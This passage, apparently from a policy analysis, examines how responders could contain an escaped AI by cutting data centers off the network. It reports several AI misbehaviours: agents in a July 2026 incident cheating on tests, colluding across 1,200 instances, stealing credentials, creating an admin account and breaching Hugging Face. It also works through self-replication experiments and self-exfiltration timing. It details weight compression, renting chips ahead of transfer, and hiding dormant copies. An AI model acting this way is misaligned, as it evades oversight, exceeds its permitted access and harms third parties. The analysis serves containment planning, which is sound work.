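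The team then tested whether the copies could copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and moved through four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, only 9 percent succeeded at the second step of the chain and 6 percent at the third.

The servers in these tests were easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defenses a real company would normally have, and the prompt told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs. But better defenses do not guarantee protection. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according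 to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

Guan and colleagues released their worm into a network of 33 machines, a mix of Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and let it run for seven days. Over 15 runs, it took control of an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, and exploited them. The team had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, so the share of machines infected is weak evidence of how far the worm would spread in a well-run company. And since the weaker machines relied on others for their reasoning, fewer than 20 of the infected machines were running a model. Still, the worm used a small open-weight model on one GPU, a class of model that earlier researchers had dismissed as too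 weak for the task.

In the most recent test, from October 2026, Zhou and Freeman had GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, spread a small model across an isolated network of eight machines. The small model reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other, according to 量子位. When each new copy inherited notes on earlier failures, the installation success rate rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. But the researchers had removed some of the security steps, as Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many steps of the task individually but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate.

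Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, asking whether each study measured what it claimed to and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their weakest grade, because the two studies they found had conflicting results. Their review only covers systems up to mid-2025, so it misses the improvement in the table above, but their criticism of artificial settings also applies to the newer tests. That criticism may be impossible to answer in full, because nobody can responsibly release a self-copying AI on the open internet to see how far it gets.

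The tests show that current models can copy themselves, or another model, between weakly defended machines when told to. They have not shown a model doing this across well-defended networks for weeks unnoticed. There is also little evidence that models would try it unprompted. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. I think this is still enough for emergency planners to take seriously the possibility of copies spreading to many sites, because an emergency of this kind begins with a model doing something its developers did not expect, and models' ability to copy themselves has improved very fast.

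### The arithmetic of finding every copy

Suppose responders have a 0.95 probability of finding and cutting off each site, independently of the others. The probability that they cut off all *n* sites is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Sites | Chance of catching all, at 0.95 each | Copies missed on average | Chance of catching all, at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.87 |
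| 50 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 10 | 0.13 |

If responders have a 95 percent chance of isolating each site, independently of the others, they will probably succeed in isolating all the sites when there are three. With 14 sites they are slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, and with 200 they have practically no chance. To do as well against 200 sites as against three, they would need a success rate of about 99.92 percent at each one. I chose 95 percent for illustration, and it is probably too high for sites that nobody has on a list.

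Outcomes at real sites are correlated, though, which can help or hurt containment. Copies of the same model may leave the same traces, so a cloud company that learns to recognize one can find many. They may also share a hiding place that nobody thinks to check. Suppose the search catches the copy at each site with probability 0.99 nine times out of ten, and with probability 0.59 the other time. The average chance of catching any one copy is still 0.95. The chance of catching all 200 rises to about 12 percent, thousands of times higher than if the sites were independent, but when the search goes badly, about 82 copies survive instead of the ten expected with independent sites.

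Some sites may also be out of reach. If ten of the 200 are in a country that refuses to cooperate, responders cannot cut off all 200, even if they are certain to cut off the other 190. The average success rate is 0.95 here too. A few unreachable sites therefore matter much more than a slightly lower success rate everywhere.

A single surviving copy that keeps doubling would also grow back to 200 in fewer than eight doublings. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy under very favorable conditions, and at that rate recovery would take four to eight hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a network of household devices to double over days. At three days per doubling, recovery would take a little over three weeks.

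Responders who can keep searching don't have to catch every copy at once, because the population shrinks whenever they remove more than half of the copies in the time it takes to double. Suppose there are 200 copies, each search catches 95 percent of them, and the population doubles once between searches. On average, the first search leaves ten copies, which become 20, and the second leaves one, which becomes two. The third leaves an average of 0.1, so the chance that no copies survive is at least 0.9, compared with 0.00004 for a single search.

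To work, the second search has to be fast and as good at finding the remaining copies as the first was at finding the original ones, and neither is likely. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the copies double every three days, ten become about a hundred in that time. A copy that escaped the first search because it runs in an account nobody knows about will probably escape the second for the same reason.

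Copies that aren't running are even harder to contain. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that people are relaxing their emergency measures, the program reassembles the weights and restarts the AI. This is speculative, and the process would be slow and awkward. But a search for busy chips would not find such a copy, and the AI would return once the measures were lifted. If the model is openly available, anyone can download the weights again, so responders can hope to eliminate only the particular agent, with its instructions, memory and stolen accounts.

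### Shutting down the whole internet

If responders cannot find every site, they might try to disconnect all of them at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice, without lengthy coordination with other countries. The scenario is an extreme emergency in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. There are three ways to attempt such a shutdown.

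The networks that make up the internet announce to neighboring networks which addresses they can reach. If the biggest ones, known as Tier 1 providers, all withdrew these announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. According to Vermeer, this would work only if the US government controlled nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once, though most are probably based abroad, and could stop their traffic quickly. The AI would also have to be unable to set up its own routes through smaller and private networks, and Vermeer doubts this would hold for a very capable system.

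**Domain names.** The domain name system translates names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers disrupting this system the more tractable option, but other servers keep their own records, so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day. Very few people could do without domain names, but an AI could by saving the numerical addresses in advance.

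Responders could physically disconnect internet exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 active exchange points, or more than 1,500 by another count, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them all would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country. Satellites and large technology companies' private links would remain. Vermeer judges a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful amount of time.

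Vermeer writes that even a successful shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Each copy would still have its chips and electricity, as in an isolated data center, and people would have to hunt the copies down without using the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile, payments, public safety services and industrial control systems would be failing. Vermeer also doubts that the paper's two other options, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space and specialized AI tools that fight the rogue AI, would be reliable.

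Vermeer's study gives good reason to doubt that a worldwide shutdown would work, but very little reason to doubt local measures such as disconnecting a single data center. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, including dividing up a network and cutting a data center's power, and says the alternatives left out are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy.

### What partial disruption can still do

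Commenting on Vermeer's analysis, Gruetzemacher argues that responders don't need a complete shutdown, because disrupting part of the network would still be useful, although the AI would probably keep spreading. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic.

Slower connections could delay copying a great deal. The weights of the larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes around 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and more than a day at 10 megabits per second. Responders have to remove copies faster than the AI makes them, so this delay could decide whether the number of copies grows or shrinks. Smaller models would help the AI because they take less time to send over a slow connection.

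Partial disruption of the network would slow the spread of new copies much more than it would slow coordination among existing ones, because a message telling other copies what to do may be only a few lines of text, and almost any surviving connection can carry it. The disruption would also slow the responders, who need to exchange far more information. Guan and colleagues suggest a less drastic version, in which organizations divide their internal networks into sections and require every machine to prove that it is allowed to connect. That slows a worm without cutting off everyone else's internet, but it has to be in place before the emergency.

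The number of data centers that would have to be disconnected is unlikely to grow gradually. Gruetzemacher expects it to jump from one to very many, which is plausible for independent copies. An AI that can install itself at a second site without permission can probably do the same at a tenth, and the tests by Air and colleagues suggest that it might do so within hours.

If there is such a jump, isolation is most useful before it. Gruetzemacher describes a short phase in which a highly capable AI has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. After that, responders may have to disrupt networks on a large scale without knowing exactly which machines to target. Colgan and colleagues add that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if the AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

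## Whether every link can be cut, by whom and at what cost

While an AI still runs at only one known site, containing it depends on cutting every network link out of the building. The company that runs the data center can cut most of them in minutes. Officials forcing the cut from outside need help from many other companies, and US law gives them little power to compel that help.

### The links that leave a large site

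A large site has at least five kinds of link to the outside:

- Fiber from internet carriers. The carriers own the cables, and the data center operator controls the room where they enter the building, so either can disconnect them.
- The owner's private fiber to its other sites. The owner controls the equipment at both ends, though it may lease the fiber itself from a telecommunications company.
- Management connections, which let engineers reach the machines from elsewhere when the main network fails. The operator's network team controls most of these, but contractors who look after the cooling or the generators may have their own.
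- Satellite and mobile links. The satellite or phone company can cancel the service, but only somebody on the site can find a device that isn't on any list.
- People who carry data out on a drive, or read a message on a screen and act on it. Their employer and the site's guards have some control over them.

A large data center usually has cables from several carriers entering at two or more points, so that accidental damage to one cable, such as from digging, doesn't take the site offline. This redundancy also makes a deliberate disconnection more work, because every cable has to be cut.

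Management connections are probably the easiest links to overlook. They are designed to keep working when everything else has failed, and responders may want to leave them connected for their own use.

A pocket-sized drive can hold the weights of the largest openly available models, so the site needs guards to search people as they leave. It also needs a rule about who may read what the model writes.

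### When the operator makes the cut

On October 4, 2021, Facebook accidentally took all its data centers off the network. During routine maintenance, engineers ran a command to check the spare capacity of the backbone between data centers, and it took down every backbone connection. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours, while the machines in the data centers still had power.

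Getting back online took much longer than going offline. The company later explained that its engineers had lost both their normal remote access and their backup management network. They had to send people to the sites to work on the equipment by hand, and strict physical security slowed them down. An operator planning an emergency cut should have staff in the building before giving the command.

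The accident is good evidence that an operator can stop a site's ordinary traffic almost at once. It is weaker evidence that an operator can close every path, because nobody was trying to get a message out and an engineer's mobile phone would still have worked.

Engineers can cut a link in software or by hand, but anything with access to the same controls can reverse a software cut. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI might compromise the systems that would carry a shutdown order. If that is possible, staff should pull the cables out of the equipment and guard the room.

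All this assumes that the operator wants to act. The same white paper describes four ways in which the people in charge of a system could fail to stop it:

1. The developer is unwilling, for commercial or legal reasons.
2. The developer is unable, because the AI is acting by itself.
3. The AI has turned the system's own credentials and monitoring against it.
4. Nobody can agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control.

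A capable AI could cause any of these by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise give the order. Because a hostile system would try to make all four happen together, Colgan and colleagues think it a mistake to treat that combination as very bad luck. Disconnection by the operator works best early, when the staff still trust their monitoring and the AI has had little time to influence them.

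### When outsiders have to force it

Anyone forcing a cut from outside would have to contact the transit providers, internet exchanges and any colocation operator, each with its own lawyers, technicians and customers. Some of the largest colocation sites host more than a hundred networks, and perhaps only the tenant and the operator have a complete list of the tenant's connections.

A single missed path can keep a site online, because when a connection disappears, routers (the machines that direct traffic) send traffic over another path to the same destination. If nine of ten carriers disconnect a site, its traffic moves to the tenth, and the site remains online with much less capacity.

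After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American carriers Cogent and Lumen cut their connections to Russian networks. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2022) describes the effect as fewer paths to the rest of the internet. It explains that a carrier can refuse the other network's traffic or physically disconnect the hardware. The Russian networks still had other carriers, so two companies acting alone could make their connections worse but not remove them. A data center with several carriers would be in much the same position.

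How easily a data center's links can be cut depends heavily on who owns the building. In a colocation data center, the landlord controls the rooms where tenants' cables meet the carriers', so one cooperative company could disconnect nearly all of a tenant's wired links. In the imagined attack on hospitals and utilities, the AI runs on rented machines in this kind of data center, so the landlord is the obvious company to contact first. A cloud company's own campus has no landlord to turn to if the company is unwilling to disconnect it, because the company also owns the building, the routers and the private fiber.

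Officials could get around this by entering the building with a court order and cutting the cables where they come in. They would then have to persuade far fewer companies, but they would need people who can tell which cable is which, and they would still have to search for wireless devices. Once inside, they could also reach the switches to cut the power.

### Why partial isolation is weaker than it looks

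Leaving a few low-bandwidth connections open for remote monitoring, a hospital or the fire alarm seems like a small concession, because the site has still lost nearly all of its bandwidth.

Bandwidth is a poor measure of what the AI can still do. Suppose the model's weights take up one terabyte and a word of plain text takes up six bytes.

| Speed of the remaining line | Time to send the weights | Words it can carry per second |
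|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 21 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 210,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 2,100 |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 21 |

At 100 kilobits per second, a large model's weights are practically impossible to move out of the data center, but even the slowest link in the table transmits text faster than people speak. Partial isolation can therefore be quite good at keeping a large model from copying itself out while doing little to stop it from acting outside the data center.

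Restricting the line to approved services offers only limited protection. A hospital that keeps its connection still receives the misaligned model's output, and its staff or software still act on it. An approved service may also connect to other networks. Responders would have to examine each approved service and everything it connects to, under time pressure.

A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Power plants use them to report readings without letting anyone send commands in. An outward-facing diode would let engineers monitor an isolated site, but they would also receive whatever the model wrote. If the diode faced inward, it would keep the model's output in, but the engineers couldn't see whether their commands had worked. A person inside the building could instead read the monitors and report by phone. This would be slower, and the person would also be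 a link, but they could be told to pass on only a few kinds of fact.

Developers partially isolate models in restricted environments, and this isolation has already failed at least once. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model reached the outside from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until October 1, and in November it described environments where models train without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

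An automatic stop also seems to have failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, says that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. EconoTimes' summary of OpenAI's November account doesn't mention this failure but doesn't contradict it. The summary describes a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that also halts the most capable research models if the control system itself becomes unavailable, as one would want after an automatic stop had failed.

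OpenAI had designed the restrictions, owned the monitoring and received the alarm almost at once. An outside authority that leaves selected services open at someone else's data center should therefore expect to do worse. OpenAI now tests its barriers by having teams of its own models try to get past them, which an emergency responder would have no time to do. Even with these tests, OpenAI does not claim the barriers are impossible to breach.

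### Who may order a cut in the United States

The owner of a site may disconnect it at any time, subject to its contracts with customers. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer's account under its terms of service. Other parties have little power to cut connections.

Section 706 of the Communications Act is the nearest thing to a federal power over network links. It lets the president close facilities for "wire communication", a term that includes cables, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The president can close radio transmitters on those grounds and also in a public peril, disaster or other national emergency. In an AI emergency without a war or threat of war, the president would therefore have a stronger legal basis for closing a site's satellite and mobile links than for closing the fiber that carries nearly all its traffic. Nobody has tested either part of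 the law on a runaway AI.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions, applies to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. It isn't clear that the act covers an American model in an American data center.

Courts can order particular companies to act. In 2011 the Justice Department got a court order against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and used substitute servers to send the malware a command to stop running. The case is a useful precedent for cutting a controller off from the machines it directs. But investigators prepared that operation in advance, whereas with an AI they would have to persuade a judge of the facts while it was still active.

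These gaps matter most in moderate emergencies. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials facing a threat to civilization might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They worry instead about a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, where a company could reasonably refuse to cooperate and a judge could reasonably hesitate.

### The federal bills

Congress has not yet closed the gap. The main proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

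The bill would make covered companies keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop a model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut it down

After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

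The bill's list of actions does not include network disconnection. The bill says an order "may include" the listed actions, so the department could perhaps also tell a company to disconnect its own site. It could not use the bill to give orders to carriers, internet exchanges or a landlord that doesn't sell the model. A developer that rents its chips might therefore receive an order that the department could not give to the company that controls the cables.

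Isolation would fit rather well with another part of the bill, which would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity. Machines that are cut off from the network but left running keep the contents of their memory, which investigators could lose if the power were shut off.

The limits on coverage are more serious. A system is covered only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million, the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and the company offers it to others. The mid-sized firm in the hospital scenario would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold. The developer that licensed the model to the firm might be covered, but it has no control over the adapted agent.

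The bill also excludes incidents in structured testing. It might not have applied to the breach of Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

Two more bills followed in September, both described in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). One is the AI Emergency Button Act, from the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr. The other, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. Those standards could help if they had operators keep a current list of every link and practice cutting them. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and give too little detail on how to carry out that decision.

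### California's order

In an executive order on September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement two years earlier, asked two state agencies to recommend by November 16 how the state could require one (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order created no power to shut anything down, and CBS News noted that it did not yet require a shutoff (*Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

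Recommendations released on November 18 would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut down their models.

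Both accounts describe a power over AI companies and their models, and neither mentions carriers or network links. The recommendations also have no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators could not propose new bills until December 7. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

Requiring companies to demonstrate a shutdown might improve isolation more than the emergency power itself, because a company that has to prove its shutdown works will probably discover a forgotten management line or a contractor's modem beforehand. But a state order has limited reach. Many of the companies are in California, while the sites in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas and the local carriers that serve them are outside the state.

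### Governments that cut networks often

Other governments often disconnect people from the internet. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) reports 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and at least 244 more in 2025 by the time it was written. Some, as in Afghanistan and Tanzania, were total. Others blocked mobile internet but not broadband, or blocked only certain news sites and messaging services.

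A government with enough control over its carriers can order them to cut connections. But national internet shutdowns make isolating a data center look easier than it is, because a censor doesn't need a perfect result. A shutdown that silences 95 percent of a country has probably done what the government wanted, even if some people get messages out by satellite, but an AI can still act if its data center keeps 5 percent of its connections.

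The same record is a good argument against giving US officials a general power to turn off networks. Schneier on Security warns that shutdowns can worsen or conceal human rights abuses. A power limited to the links of a named data center, with a time limit and quick court review, would be much harder to use against the public and closer to what isolation requires.

### What isolating a cloud region would break

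Cloud companies sell computing by region, a group of data centers in one area that customers treat as a single location. The failure of Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region on October 20, 2025 is the best indication of how much disruption isolating a region would cause. A fault in Amazon's automated software left DynamoDB, a major database service, without a working network address. Amazon fixed that within about three hours, but the resulting problems lasted roughly 15.

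Snapchat, Roblox, Signal and Venmo were among the services that failed, and customers of several British banks had trouble getting into their accounts. CyberCube, which analyzes cyber risk for insurers, made a preliminary estimate of $38 million to $581 million in insured losses. If losses grew in proportion to time, a week-long outage would cost insurers between about $400 million and $6.5 billion. The total loss would be higher, because many companies have no such insurance and many policies pay nothing for the first several hours.

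Isolating the same region would do more damage than the outage did. During the outage, Amazon's network links stayed up and machines that were already running mostly kept running, so many customers had slow or faulty service rather than none. Isolation would make everything in the region unreachable at once, including data that customers had stored nowhere else. The damage would also extend beyond Virginia, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changing customers' access permissions, depend on systems there.

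Cutting off a dedicated AI site would probably do less damage than the outage did. Northern Virginia is Amazon's oldest region and has an unusually large share of ordinary business computing. A campus full of AI chips hosts fewer banks and messaging apps, so a cut would mostly interrupt AI services and the work that depends on them. Operators could also give some warning and move essential customers first, though this would give the AI time too.

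Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers with their own power and networking, so that customers can run their programs in several zones and survive the loss of one. If responders can tell which building the AI runs in, isolating that building should be far less disruptive than isolating the region. But they would also have to cut its private links to neighboring buildings, which normally carry the traffic that helps customers' programs keep running when a zone is lost.

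Losing a few billion dollars in a week would be easy to justify if the AI were breaking into hospitals across the country, but early in an incident the only evidence may be one strange log file, which would make the loss hard to justify. The House bill would have officials consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help only if it didn't have the same fault and could run somewhere still connected to the network.

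## Whether the cut comes before copies leave

Disconnecting a data center contains the AI only if no copy has already left. Whether responders are in time depends on four durations:

time to detect + time to decide + time to cut < time the AI needs to establish itself elsewhere

Timing starts when the AI first has a working route to the outside. Detection ends when a person or a program detects a problem, and the decision ends when someone with authority orders the cut. Staff already on site can carry it out in minutes, so the time spent on detection and decision usually determines whether the cut comes soon enough. Meanwhile, the AI has to send its weights out, find chips that can run them and start the copy.

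### How long a copy takes to leave

The largest openly available models are roughly one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending a model that size takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. At the faster speed, responders would have to notice the transfer, decide to cut the connection and cut it in less time than many companies need to get the right people on a call.

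Compression shortens these times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could probably compress a model to about one bit per parameter. At that rate, a one-terabyte model stored at eight bits per parameter would shrink to 125 gigabytes.

| Outgoing speed | Full weights (1 terabyte) | Compressed weights (125 gigabytes) |
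|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 250 kilobits per second | about a year | about 46 days |

Such heavy compression damages the model, and the estimate assumes that the thief can retrain it afterward. An escaping AI would therefore save time on the transfer but need more computing power at the destination.

An ordinary file server can store a terabyte of copied weights, but running them takes something like sixteen H100s. Renting those chips requires an account, money and sometimes an identity check, which could add hours or days. An AI that plans ahead can avoid this delay by renting the chips first, which takes only a few short messages, and sending the weights once the machines are ready. Responders also can't count on the search for chips as extra time, because a program already running outside,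 or a person the AI has persuaded, could load the weights weeks after the cut. It is therefore safer to cut the network before the transfer finishes.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an AI that leaves its weights behind and sets up agents on a downloaded open model, because it only has to send out instructions and passwords.

### Limits on outgoing data

Long before any emergency, an operator can limit how much data may leave the place where the weights are stored, which would slow any attempt to copy them out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The limit works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers.

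The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting model weights, recommends enforcing the limit on outbound data in hardware and setting it according to the size of the model. A hardware limit applies even if nobody notices an attempt to copy the weights out. A software limit is weaker because an AI that gains control of the network equipment could raise it.

A busy site can't set the limit very low because it has to send out a lot of text. If it writes for 100,000 people at once, at about 200 bytes per second each, it sends 20 megabytes per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 14 hours. But text compresses well. If the operator shrinks the answers to a tenth of their size before they leave, it can set the limit ten times lower, and the terabyte would take almost six days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and proposes that the most capable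 models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for users outside.

Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 in *Activating ASL3 protections*, which calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (egress is data on its way out). The company expected to eventually set them so low that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out before anyone noticed. OpenAI has been restricting its research clusters to approved destinations since the summer of 2026 and adding detectors for unusual volumes of outgoing data, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A cap increases the time the AI needs to copy its weights out, while a detector helps people notice sooner, which is useful only if somebody acts on the alert.

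### Eleven days in July 2026

The best evidence on how long it takes to detect an attack and decide how to respond comes from the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, which led to the attack.

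Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team sees some of it. |
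| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI takes the service offline, closes the weaknesses it knows about and puts a rebuilt version online. |
| July 7 | The tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 19 | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation. |
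| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and blocks outgoing connections from the research environment. |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under July 8, but according to the timestamps in the technical report, the rebuilt service came online early on July 6. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours later.

The alert came on July 19, eleven and a half days later. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours after that. Before they did, agents in OpenAI's research systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account.

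These delays would have been far too long for a terabyte of weights. In five and a half hours, a link can send 25 copies at 10 gigabits per second, or a quarter of one copy at 100 megabits per second. To keep the transfer from finishing before the alert on July 19, OpenAI would have had to limit the speed to about 8 megabits per second, or about 1 megabit per second for the compressed version.

Detection was slow partly because of where the agents ran. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company closely monitored agents on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to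 protect Hugging Face. But the alert could have come as much as two days after the agents got online, long enough to send a terabyte twice at 100 megabits per second.

The delay in deciding was at least as serious. OpenAI had a usable warning on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and another on July 5. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how extensively the agents were communicating, although a different team had noticed signs of it in May. Faster cables or better switches would not have helped, because different staff had different pieces of the evidence and nobody with the power to stop the tests had put them together.

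### What an earlier cut would have stopped

A full cut at any time before July 11 would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents sent their commands from OpenAI's research environment, and neither OpenAI nor the independent investigators describe a copy of the model running anywhere else. The agents acted on other companies' machines, but the computing that directed them stayed in one place, and isolation works best in that situation.

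In early July, OpenAI closed the known weaknesses instead of making a full cut. It left the rebuilt service able to reach the internet because the agents needed it to install software. The agents soon found another way through. A responder who doesn't know every weakness is safer cutting all the links first and restoring them one at a time.

By midday on July 12, a cut would have achieved less. Agents had already taken passwords and private data and put some of the data in public places. The programs they had left on Hugging Face's servers would have received no new orders, but Hugging Face would still have had to find those programs and change its passwords.

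The July 20 block came too late to help Hugging Face. Most of the agents had stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI learned of its part a week later, from an alert about different activity.

Even a complete internet cutoff in June would have left the agents able to attack OpenAI's internal systems, as they did until July 19. It would have made some of that work harder, but stopping the attacks required ending the test runs.

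### Whether any weights left

Model weights probably did not leave OpenAI. The company describes no such transfer, and the largest file whose size it gives was 731 megabytes, which the agents were bringing in. The agents wanted to pass a test, and moving their own weights would not have helped them do that.

However, OpenAI does not explicitly rule it out, and the independent investigators did not check. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter post with the same title as the investigation, lists the extent of the security compromise among the questions outside its scope. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings but has not published a separate CrowdStrike report on the weights.

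Some people also worry about copies inside OpenAI. Technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments on OpenAI's own machines after July 12, according to The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*. This means only that the possibility hasn't been ruled out, and no one has identified such a deployment. But OpenAI had trouble listing everything it was running. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload of the affected model family was shut down and its weights were locked away. On July 29, they shut down another version they had since found, which had been getting little traffic.

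Cutting the building's outside links would still contain a hidden copy inside the company, but not one outside it. The agents in the incident had some of what they would have needed to start an outside copy. They held credentials for several of Hugging Face's cloud environments, which might have given them access to chips. They also had days of internet access and a different goal, so the incident is weak evidence that an AI would fail to copy itself out.

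### The self-exfiltration window

Cutting data centers off the network can still contain an escaped AI during the short phase when it depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this phase the "self-exfiltration window" (exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of data).

The window is one of four situations that Gruetzemacher defines by how capable a hostile AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself:

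| | Little embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that people can contain without much trouble | A swarm of simple agents that copy themselves across many devices |
| **Highly capable** | The self-exfiltration window | A powerful AI with its own resources and prepared countermeasures |

A highly capable AI moves from the left column to the right when the window closes. The window's length is the right-hand side of the timing condition, so limiting outgoing data lengthens the window.

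Responders will probably not notice when an AI first gets the chance to copy itself out. OpenAI's agents had outside access for eleven and a half days before the alert that led to their discovery, and the first unauthorized access was six weeks earlier still. By that measure, responders had weeks to cut the network before copies left, but only because the agents did not use the time to install themselves elsewhere. An AI that wanted to could have done so within an hour if it had a fast connection and chips ready to run the copy.

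### Building the cut so that it fails closed

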